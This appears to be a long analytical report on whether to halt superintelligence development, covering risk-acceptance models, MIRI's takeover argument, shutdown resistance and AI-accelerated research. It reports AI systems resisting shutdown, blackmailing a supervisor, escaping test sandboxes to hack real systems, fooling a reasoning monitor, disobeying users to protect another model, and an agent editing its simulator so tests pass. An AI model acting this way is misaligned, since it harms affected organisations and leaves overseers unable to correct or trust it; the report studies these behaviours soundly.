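Each further year brings 10% more consumption and puts every life at risk. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times an average person's yearly consumption. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so this ratio rises. Society should stop when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, society should continue until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

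How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people. Jones first assumes logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of life then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold first, which takes 40 years. The cumulative hazard over that time is 0.4, so society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists often assume that the value of extra consumption falls faster, which they express as a coefficient of risk aversion above 1, the value for logarithmic utility. With a coefficient of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. With a coefficient of 3, it should accept a total risk of only 2%.

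A small change in the estimated risk can matter just as much. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is 5. Life is already worth more than that, so society should not use the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility.

Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble and allows for medical benefits. Without AI, the economy grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting if AI raises growth to 10%.

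| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Wealth alone cannot justify much risk for cautious people. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, even infinite consumption would raise the cut-off for acceptable risk only to 7.1%, because money can improve their lives only so much. In the model, the benefit of a longer life has no such limit. Medical progress can therefore outweigh a large risk, because people are trading one chance of death for another.

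Jones does not model waiting until AI is safer, but says delay may be the best choice while the risk is still falling. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies also counts as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, as Jones acknowledges, and their cut-offs for acceptable risk should be lower.

People who accept a risk from AI can still have good reason to spend money reducing it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and estimates how much safety is worth. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person. After allowing for spending that achieves little, Jones finds that most of the cases considered justify spending at least 1% of national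 income a year to reduce the risk. That calculation places no value on future generations.

### The cost of delay in lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats survival as a reason both for and against building superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured disease and aging could save most of them. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

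In the basic model, people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, their risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives them about 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching superintelligence gives a longer expected life whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, where *x* is the chance of extinction, so it does for any *x* below about 97%.

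The cut-off is so high because the model assumes that successful AI would give people 1,400 years. If it gave them 60, the same reasoning would allow a risk of only 33%. The model also compares launching immediately with never launching, whereas supporters of a halt would resume work once it was safe.

Bostrom therefore adds a model in which safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying of other causes. It is worth waiting as long as another year of research saves more lives than the year costs. In the formula for the best delay, the remaining risk at the time of launch is

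(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the present death rate (1/40 a year), *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the danger. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch once it is down to about 19%. Starting from 50%, that takes nine years. If the risk halves every year, they should wait until it reaches 3.4%, which takes about four years. If it falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that they should accept the 50% and launch now.

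A delay of decades is best only if the initial danger is very high and safety research is slow but not useless. For example, with a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best delay is 31 years. MIRI's view of alignment is fairly close to this, so someone who shares its view of the danger could support a long halt even under Bostrom's assumptions.

The model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year at every age. The real figure is about 0.75% of the world's population, because most deaths come in old age. A 5% risk of killing all 8.2 billion people is equivalent to 410 million deaths, which is about six and a half years of deaths at the present rate but about two years at the model's rate. With realistic ages, the best delays would probably be longer.

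The best time to build superintelligence would be later if longevity medicine advanced without it. Bostrom agreed with this after an online commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that he treats the possibility as a side case. MIRI expects a halt to leave narrow medical AI legal, so deaths might fall during the halt itself. Another reader pointed out that the model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Including them would lower the acceptable risk.

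### If future generations count

Bostrom's calculation includes only people who already exist. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the original plan included a second analysis aimed at minimizing extinction risk. Counting future people equally changes the answer a great deal, because extinction would prevent every later generation from living, while a 50-year delay would take up only a small part of a future that might last a million years.

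From this point of view, the main drawback of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs that danger against the danger of launching AGI. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and concluded that selfish people should accept more risk.

Suppose that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, that a successful superintelligence would remove them, and that safety research cuts the AI risk by 10% a year. The best time to launch is then when the AI risk has fallen to about 0.9%, compared with 19% in Bostrom's model. Starting from 50%, the risk would take 38 years to fall to 0.9%, but only nine to fall to 19%. The 0.1% is invented, and a higher background risk would make it better to launch sooner.

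Jones finds that giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk. If AI halves the death rate as well as bringing wealth, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too, and with little discounting their extra years add up to an enormous benefit. If AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk, from 7.1% to 3.1% in the case of infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2.

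This result depends on the same now-or-never choice as Bostrom's basic model. Jones compares a world in which people take the gamble with one in which the death rate never falls. If people could develop the same medicine after a halt, only those who died in the meantime would miss it, and later generations would get the benefit without the extra risk. So counting future people gives a strong reason to wait, provided that the halt makes AI safer and does not become permanent.

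### Consent

All these calculations add up gains and losses across the whole population and treat a chosen risk the same as an imposed one. Jan Kulveit, a researcher who works on AI risk, used the surgery comparison to make this point in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper. A patient decides whether to have an operation, whereas a social planner decides for everyone in Bostrom's model. The model also gives little weight to people's wish to see their children live or to keep the world from ending.

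Bostrom replied that the paper does discuss concern for children, and that concern for parents counts in the opposite direction. He defends the focus on existing people as one component of ethics worth studying separately, but does not endorse it as a complete view.

Averages can also hide who is harmed. Bostrom notes that the extinction probability could stand for the expected share of people who die. A plan that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years would then barely pass the basic test. Hardly anyone would think they had the right to approve such a plan on behalf of the 97%.

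A rule that no one may be put at risk without their consent forbids too much. It would ban air travel, because airliners put people on the ground at slight risk and no airline asks each of them for permission. Eight billion people will never agree unanimously about AI, partly because their interests differ. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. A halt could deprive a dying patient of the chance of a cure, and most such patients would have no say in it. A defender of the rule can answer that failing to provide a cure is different from killing someone, but that distinction is controversial.

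A workable requirement for consent relies on public decisions instead of individual ones. The Superintelligence Statement comes close to this because it makes strong public support a condition for lifting the prohibition. Consent through legislatures and treaties still leaves out children and future people. It also leads to a different halt from MIRI's, since an informed public could vote to accept a risk that MIRI considers far too high, or refuse one that MIRI's researchers thought they had dealt with.

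### Testing the verdict at three levels of risk

The next table applies several of these standards to extinction risks of 0.1%, 5% and 50%. The aviation row allows each of three companies a one-in-a-billion risk per hour for five years, or about 0.013% in total. The last two rows assume that research reduces the danger by 10% a year.

| Standard | 0.1% | 5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation limit | Reject | Reject | Reject |
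| Jones, faster growth only, risk aversion of 2 | Accept | Reject, narrowly | Reject |
| Jones, with half the death rate as well | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Bostrom, now or never | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Bostrom, with the option of waiting | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 9 years |
| Future generations count | Launch now | Wait 16 years | Wait 38 years |

At a risk of 0.1%, only the aviation limit and a strict demand for consent rule out going ahead. By Jones's method, avoiding even this risk would be worth about $10,000 to each American, which could pay for a great deal of safety research. But a decades-long halt to frontier AI would be hard to justify over a danger equivalent to about seven weeks of ordinary deaths, unless future generations count and the background risk is very low.

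The standards differ most when the risk is 5%. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today, and expects AI to bring large medical benefits, can reasonably accept that risk. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations should want a long delay if research is making steady progress. Since 5% is within the range that surveys of AI researchers report, much of the disagreement over the first premise may be about ethics rather than facts.

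At a 50% risk, Bostrom's now-or-never test is the only standard in the table that accepts an immediate launch. If waiting is possible, Bostrom's formula favors a delay only if safety research cuts the danger by more than about 2.3% a year. With slower progress, people now alive would do better to launch at once, so someone who counts only them and expects little from research could reject the premise even at 50%. If the danger falls by 10% a year, the best delay for people now alive is nine years, so rejecting the present course does not by itself justify a halt of several decades.

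## Whether loss of control is the likely outcome

The second premise is that if developers build superintelligence soon, loss of control is the likely result. Barnett and Scher rely mostly on other people's work to support it. The best-known statement of it is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who mean the title literally. In *The Problem*, a shorter version of the same case, MIRI expects human extinction if developers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

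### From training to extinction

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. This selects for behaviour without writing a goal into the model. A model might get high ratings because it pursues what its developers want, or because it pursues something else that happened to go with high ratings during training. The difference may not show until the model is used in a situation unlike those it was trained on.

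MIRI compares training with evolution. Natural selection favored only reproduction, but people ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food because that taste once kept them nourished. It often harms them now that they can buy junk food. Training is much less random than natural selection, as MIRI concedes, so the comparison proves little by itself. Some laboratory evidence also comes from CoinRun, a video game. Researchers trained a program on levels that always had a coin at the far end. When they moved the coin, the program often ran to the far end anyway. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) list such experiments among the evidence for the book's argument, but note that people dispute whether the results extend to large language models.

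Developers could still catch a bad goal if they could identify it by inspecting the finished model, but interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, does not yet allow this. They also cannot rely on behavioural tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse great power by watching them play a board game when they know you are watching. Penalising suspicious reasoning during training could make a bad goal harder to detect, since the model may learn to hide the reasoning and keep the goal.

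The next step in the argument is that almost any long-term goal gives a capable system reason to gain power and resist correction, an idea known as instrumental convergence. The chess program Stockfish captures pieces because that helps it win. A system trying to complete a long project would be less likely to succeed if people switched it off, gave it a new goal or took away its computers. Like Stockfish, it wouldn't need feelings or a survival instinct to act on this, only a persistent tendency to steer events toward a particular result. Companies are trying to build that tendency into their agents because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use.

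MIRI thinks people would fail to stop such a system. As a minimum picture of superintelligence, it imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans and so get through about 200 years of thought every week. Physical experiments would slow them down, but MIRI expects them to plan carefully and to favor tiny machines or engineered microbes, which allow faster experiments. It thinks they would beat present-day humanity for the same reason a modern army would beat a medieval one.

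Losing control of an AI system would not necessarily lead to extinction. MIRI gives three reasons to expect that it would: the system could use the materials and energy that people need to live, it could remove people because they might build a rival, or its industry could overheat the planet as a side effect. Some people hope that the system would keep humans around to trade with, since even a much stronger party can gain from trade. MIRI replies that people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars. This reply works if the system gives no weight to human survival, but a system with a little concern for people might take control and still leave them alive.

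A loss of control would be irreversible, and nobody would be left to learn from it. A misaligned system would also have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to take control, so people might get no useful warning.

### The claims that must all hold

Barrett and colleagues break the book's argument into four sub-claims: that superintelligence is reachable with current techniques, that systems made that way are not aligned with human survival, that a misaligned superintelligence would overpower human oversight, and that the first lethal failure would be final. All four have to be true for the argument to hold, so even modest doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

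| Probability of each sub-claim, given the ones before it | Probability that all four are true |
|---|---|
| 97.5% | 90% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% |

To reach 90% overall, a person has to be almost certain of every step. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance will conclude that the book is probably wrong. But multiplying the probabilities this way can mislead, because the last step is more likely if the earlier ones hold. A superintelligence that was misaligned and strong enough to overpower people could probably also hide its intentions.

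The second premise also requires fewer claims than the book's argument, because it assumes that somebody has already built superintelligence. Three sub-claims remain, and if each had a 90% probability, the probability that all three hold would be 73%. The words "current techniques" still matter, because if superintelligence requires new methods, the resulting systems might be easier to align. Barrett and colleagues point out that the book's framing leaves out such alternatives.

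They used the book as a hard test of a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a safety argument well enough to act on it. They place superintelligence in the most uncertain of four categories, which covers systems with no predecessors and no mature theory, where nobody can check the answer or the argument against experience. The evidence is mainly analogies and theory, which they call weak and contested "but not absent". They suspect that nobody could dismiss every serious objection to the book's argument, but they accept several of its assumptions as close enough to the truth to be useful, including that reinforcement learning tends to produce power-seeking.

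### How much a designer would have to specify

The informal argument does not establish how hard it would be to give a very capable system a safe objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to measure this difficulty in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study objectives that score only outcomes, such as "cure this disease". Such objectives are attractive because they let people ask for things nobody knows how to do. The alternative is to score the agent's actions directly, for instance by how closely they match what a person would do.

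In this model, a designer gives the agent a simplified version of the designer's real preferences. The agent knows how the world works and picks the plan that scores best on the simplified version. One example is an agent that maintains the software for a power grid and is scored on having fewer outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, which raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would not do this damage, because it could hardly get a software change accepted.

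The main theorem gives a minimum for *I*, the number of bits of information about the real preferences that the simplified version must contain if the result is to be safe:

*I* ≥ *D*/*p*.

Here *p* is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about a given outcome, taking whichever outcome is easiest to reach. Most outcomes are out of reach in any particular situation, so the designer has to supply many acceptable alternatives, and a smaller *p* means more of them. *D* measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. In the simplest case, where every outcome is either safe or unsafe,

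*D* = *v* log₂(*v*/*s*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *s*)),

where *s* is the share of outcomes that are safe and *v* is the chance of safety that the designer insists on.

Suppose that one outcome in a million is safe, the designer wants at least a 50% chance of safety, and *p* is one in a billion. *D* is then about 9 bits, and the designer must convey at least 9 billion bits, or 1.1 gigabytes. That is a lot of human judgement, though it would fit on a phone. Marklund and colleagues get a far larger number because they treat an outcome as a complete record of everything the agent will observe. Specifying one such record might take terabytes, and they suggest that the designer could need millions or billions of such records. Whether the task is feasible therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured.

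The theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome tells the agent nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption in a second version, where the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between them, and they argue that the requirement would still be enormous. Human preferences are surely more regular than that, since someone who knows that people object to being poisoned can guess many of their other objections.

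The theorem also requires the designer to fix the objective in advance. It does not apply if the designer can correct the objective while the agent works, or if the agent can ask when it is unsure. Nor does it directly cover most present models, since developers usually stop training before release and the finished model is not explicitly maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such models might behave as if they were maximising something.

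They also prove that, however little information the designer can convey, there is some simplified objective and some limit on capability with which the agent is better than no useful agent at all. The same objective can thus be helpful in a moderately capable system and disastrous in an extremely capable one. If so, years of good experience with weaker models would not show that stronger ones are safe. This supports a ceiling on capability, but the theorem does not establish how high it should be, and regulators could impose one without stopping all frontier work.

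### Whether a capable system would resist shutdown

An obvious objection is that people could turn a dangerous system off. Supporters of the second premise reply that the system would resist. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad examines this reply by asking whether a system would refuse a request to shut down when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe.

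Thorstad argues that instrumental convergence does not by itself show that loss of control is likely, because a system may have many goals at once. Staying switched on might help with one of them, but if the system also gave some weight to human welfare, avoiding a catastrophe could matter more to it. A catastrophe would also hinder many other goals. The argument therefore needs a further assumption about what the system's goals are and how it balances them.

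The experimental evidence is mixed. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and then warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95% of cases. When the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others lowered its rate to 2%. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Giving a reason also worked, even when the reason was that a more capable system would replace them. As Thorstad observes, nothing in these experiments was dangerous, so the models may simply have misjudged which instruction mattered more. The models tested are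 also much less capable than those of late 2026.

Thorstad also finds gaps in two mathematical arguments. Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will act to stop anyone pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad objects that the proof ignores how a request to stop could change the agent's preference. An agent that cares about people would take an urgent request as evidence that carrying on was dangerous, and might then prefer to shut down. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any objective that fits its training, and found that in some new situations most of those objectives would give the agent reason to stay on. Thorstad thinks this ignores how well models generalize. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one, even if its training never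 included albino snakes.

These objections show that a system can be capable and have goals without being likely to resist shutdown in an emergency. But most of them assume that the system cares at least somewhat about people or their wishes. Thorstad accepts that an agent that cares little about human preferences would also care little about disobeying them. If training fails to produce that concern, the usual reasons to expect resistance apply again. The dispute over shutdown therefore depends on alignment, particularly on how widely a model generalises the values it seems to learn, and Marklund and colleagues' theorem depends on much the same question.

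Researchers have also tried to remove the motive to resist shutdown. Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid games to be neutral about how long they kept running, and the agents learned this almost perfectly. Thorstad points out that such an agent will often pass up large gains it could make by continuing to run. A company might be reluctant to sell a product like that.

### What frontier models did in 2026

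The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests of hacking ability, in which developers switch off some of a model's usual safeguards and ask it to break into a practice system. In July, OpenAI (2026) gave a preliminary account of one incident in which several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. The models were supposed to be working in an isolated environment, but they found a way onto the internet. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it on its own systems. In a later technical report, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its commercial products would have classified the activity as unsafe.

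The incident fits one part of MIRI's argument well. The models treated their confinement and another company's security as obstacles to a goal. But OpenAI had given them that goal, and the account describes no attempt to gain lasting power. Even a much stronger system with the same tendencies would need longer-lasting goals to behave like the superintelligence in the book.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic had at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it blamed two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence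 in whatever way let them carry on, and recklessness.

Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying model. When Anthropic's researchers re-ran parts of its attempt with clearer signs that the systems were real, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real, but usually continued when the researchers re-ran that attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and treated the attack as allowed. When the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

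Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, worked together or tried to escape oversight, which is evidence against the idea that present models are already plotting. MIRI expects a capable misaligned system to hide its goals, which weakens this evidence, but models clumsy enough to get caught this way are probably not hiding much.

The investigation more strongly supports the claim that developers cannot tell what a model is aiming at. Even with complete transcripts and access to the model's internal workings, Anthropic could not establish whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote about being in a simulation. Its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitoring systems, which reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor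 to conclude that nothing was real.

In another set of tests, this time with internet access that the testers had deliberately enabled, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers this work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The behaviour occurred in about one run in five, so it is hard to dismiss as a fluke, at least with the safeguards off.

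Claude also overstepped in ways that Anthropic judged to be much less severe than the earlier cases and to have minimal impact. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), models exploited a basic software flaw, got around restrictions on data and limits on a tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In one example from IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. These cases suggest carelessness about the outside world rather than a drive for power. Carelessness would still be dangerous in a superintelligence, since the route to extinction that MIRI describes requires only indifference.

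Some findings do involve motives other than completing the assigned task. In case studies, Anthropic describes agents that disobeyed a user's instructions in order to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human colleague. These cases are closer to what the book predicts, but they fall far short of a lasting plan to take control.

### The case that ordinary effort will be enough

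Optimists point out that today's frontier models usually do what users mean, not just what they literally ask, and refuse many harmful requests. If developers keep improving the methods that produced this behaviour, and fix faults as they find them, superintelligence may also be aligned. In the 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that developers have far more control over a model than evolution or parents have over a person, because they can examine and adjust every number inside it.

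The best evidence for this view is that faults have become rarer after developers worked on them. In a 2025 experiment, a Claude model learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and said it had completely removed the behaviour from newer models. If that is right, the model was imitating stories, and a goal-directed system would not necessarily resort to blackmail.

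Progress since the hacking incidents supports the same conclusion. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident and found that the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Biased reasoning has also generally declined from one released model to the next. When Anthropic added more alignment training, biased reasoning declined on a test that the researchers had kept out of the training, which suggests that the models learned something more general than how to pass particular exercises.

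Anthropic's assessments of the overall danger have been fairly reassuring. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk that Anthropic's summer 2025 models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own as "very low, but not fully negligible". In a later document on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, though the model was sometimes willing to take misaligned actions to complete a task.

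MIRI would say that all this concerns only behaviour. It compares a trained model to a tamed tiger that has learned what happens when it misbehaves but does not share its keeper's interests. The newer results have a similar weakness. In Anthropic's simulated copy, the improved models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was not real, so the results don't show what they would do in a real one. A 30% rate is also high for behaviour that Anthropic had been trying hard to remove.

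A more basic difficulty is that people can correct a model only when they can recognise a bad answer. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that humans would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and that its alignment methods "will not scale to superintelligence". Optimists hope to have AI systems supervise each other. MIRI thinks this would not solve the problem, since developers would first need a supervisor whose goals they could trust.

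Falling fault rates are good evidence about the next generation of models, where people can still check much of the work and repair most mistakes. They are weaker evidence about a system that outperforms all of humanity. But optimists don't need to show that today's methods will work unchanged, because developers could learn from each generation of models if progress was slow enough and earlier models showed some warning signs.

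### Estimates from 5% to above 90%

People who have thought about these questions for years give very different probabilities. MIRI's essay collects several, and two others appear in the earlier discussion of acceptable risk.

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership | Above 90% | Extinction, without an aggressive policy response soon |
| AI Futures Project, as an illustration | 75% | Irreversible AI takeover if nobody slows development |
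| Geoffrey Hinton, April 2024 | Above 50% | "The existential threat" |
| Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, August 2023 | 10 to 90% | Extinction-level catastrophe from superintelligence |
| Geoffrey Hinton, on another occasion | 10% | AI wipes out humanity within 20 years |
| AI researchers, in surveys that Gan cites | Medians of 5 to 10% | Catastrophe, as each survey defined it |

Some sceptics decline to estimate the probability of losing control. Thorstad argues only that the case for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown is weaker than its supporters think. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Vermeer and colleagues on how difficult it is to make a well-founded claim that human extinction is inevitable.

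Estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. Someone might see a 60% chance that developers build superintelligence within 20 years, a 30% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that losing control leads to extinction. This person could answer 30% when asked about the danger of superintelligence and 9% when asked about extinction within 20 years. MIRI's figure is also conditional on governments not stepping in, while many other people probably allow for some chance that they will.

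The remaining disagreement is about what to expect when direct evidence is lacking. MIRI thinks of a superintelligence's goals as a random draw from a huge range of possibilities, most of which people would not survive. It warns that treating good and bad outcomes as equally likely just because nobody knows the details is like giving a lottery ticket a 50% chance of winning. Optimists answer that training does not pick goals at random, because developers train models on human writing and judgements, and that the results so far look much more like human values than like a random draw.

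Who gives the estimate may also matter. People usually join MIRI because they already think the danger is extreme, and AI company employees have careers and shares that depend on the work continuing. Surveys reach a wider group, but many of the researchers who respond have never studied alignment closely.

No experiment so far can show whether the probability of losing control is nearer 10% or 90%. Incidents involving real models have made misalignment harder to dismiss as speculation, but they don't show how a superintelligence would behave. Someone who estimates 10% should reject the second premise as worded, since a 10% chance does not make loss of control "likely". That person might still oppose going ahead, because some standards for acceptable risk rule out even a 5% chance. A low estimate does, however, weaken the case for gambling on a halt that might fail.

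## Whether dangers could be handled as they appear

The third premise is that the danger would come too fast for people to correct their mistakes. Most technologies improve through correction. When a bridge collapses, engineers find out why and build the next one differently. This could work for AI too if the early failures are small enough to survive and developers have time to fix the cause before a much stronger system arrives. Fast progress leaves less time for fixes and makes it more likely that the first serious failure comes from a system so powerful that people can't recover from it.

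### How AI research could speed itself up

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would take over the work of AI researchers, including writing code, designing experiments and looking for better ways to train models. The resulting models would be better researchers, so they would make the next improvement sooner. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits this loop into three stages. More capable models supply more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. Total effort also depends on having chips to run experiments, so the second stage could be weak even if labour were abundant. Progress accelerates without extra chips only if the three stages together are strong enough. Otherwise AI keeps improving, but each step takes at least as long as the one before.

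Suppose a company takes six months to produce a new generation of models. The table shows how long the sixth generation takes under three assumptions about the pace.

| Each generation takes | Time for the sixth generation | Total for all six |
|---|---|---|
| 30% less time than the last | 1 month | 18 months |
| The same time | 6 months | 36 months |
| 30% more time than the last | 22 months | 77 months |

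If developers need three months to find and repair a serious fault, they have plenty of time in the bottom two rows. In the top row, the third generation takes slightly less than three months, so from then on each new model arrives before they have repaired the previous one. They may also be using the faulty model to build its successor.

AI could also speed up repairs. The Institute for Progress, a technology policy think tank, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers spent five to seven days on the same open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97% improvement and the humans 23%. This is encouraging, but the problem had a measurable result the models could improve. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a model secretly has bad goals, so AI may speed up building stronger models more than it speeds up checking them.

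### What could slow the loop

Researchers have to try out their ideas, and trying them out takes chips. If AI makes a fraction *s* of the work *k* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to finish, doing the other half ten times faster speeds up the whole job only 1.8 times, and even doing it instantly would only double the overall speed. This calculation somewhat understates the speedup, because better researchers also choose better experiments and need fewer of them.

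Data could be another limit. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of the public training recipes and text collections of 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If future models need data that only people or slow real-world events can supply, AI researchers working at great speed could run short of it. But some of the past gain came from better ways of selecting and filtering text, and AI systems could take over that work.

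Physical work is harder to speed up. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, modelled this limit in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026). In the model, an agent keeps choosing a hypothesis to test, and a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are productive. With probability *β* the agent picks the best one, and otherwise it picks at random, so its chance of picking a productive one is *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. A superintelligence with a *β* of 0.9 therefore makes progress faster than an ordinary agent with a *β* of 0.1 by a factor of

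(0.9 + 0.1*r*)/(0.1 + 0.9*r*),

which is always below nine. Every test takes the same time, however clever the agent. In simulations, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow and physical, compared with 9.4 when they were quick and digital.

The ceiling of nine comes from the values chosen for *β*, so it can't be used to estimate how much faster a real superintelligence would be. A real one might also run thousands of tests at once or invent quicker ones, as MIRI expects. The argument that it would have to wait for experiments is more convincing, but that delay would protect people mainly against inventions that need a laboratory. Luuk accepts that the argument is much weaker for purely digital work, which includes hacking and most AI research. Luuk also calls a transition fast only if it happens within minutes to a couple of weeks,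 so one lasting six months would count as slow but could still be too quick for governments to correct their mistakes.

### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

The most direct evidence comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The team found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

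The estimate is rough. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

The assessment had a large effect on forecasts. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the AI Futures Project's expectations had hardly changed. The project calculated from METR's findings that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November.

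The project then revised its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, though their methods give different dates. They count AI researchers as superhuman roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

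| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The project's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
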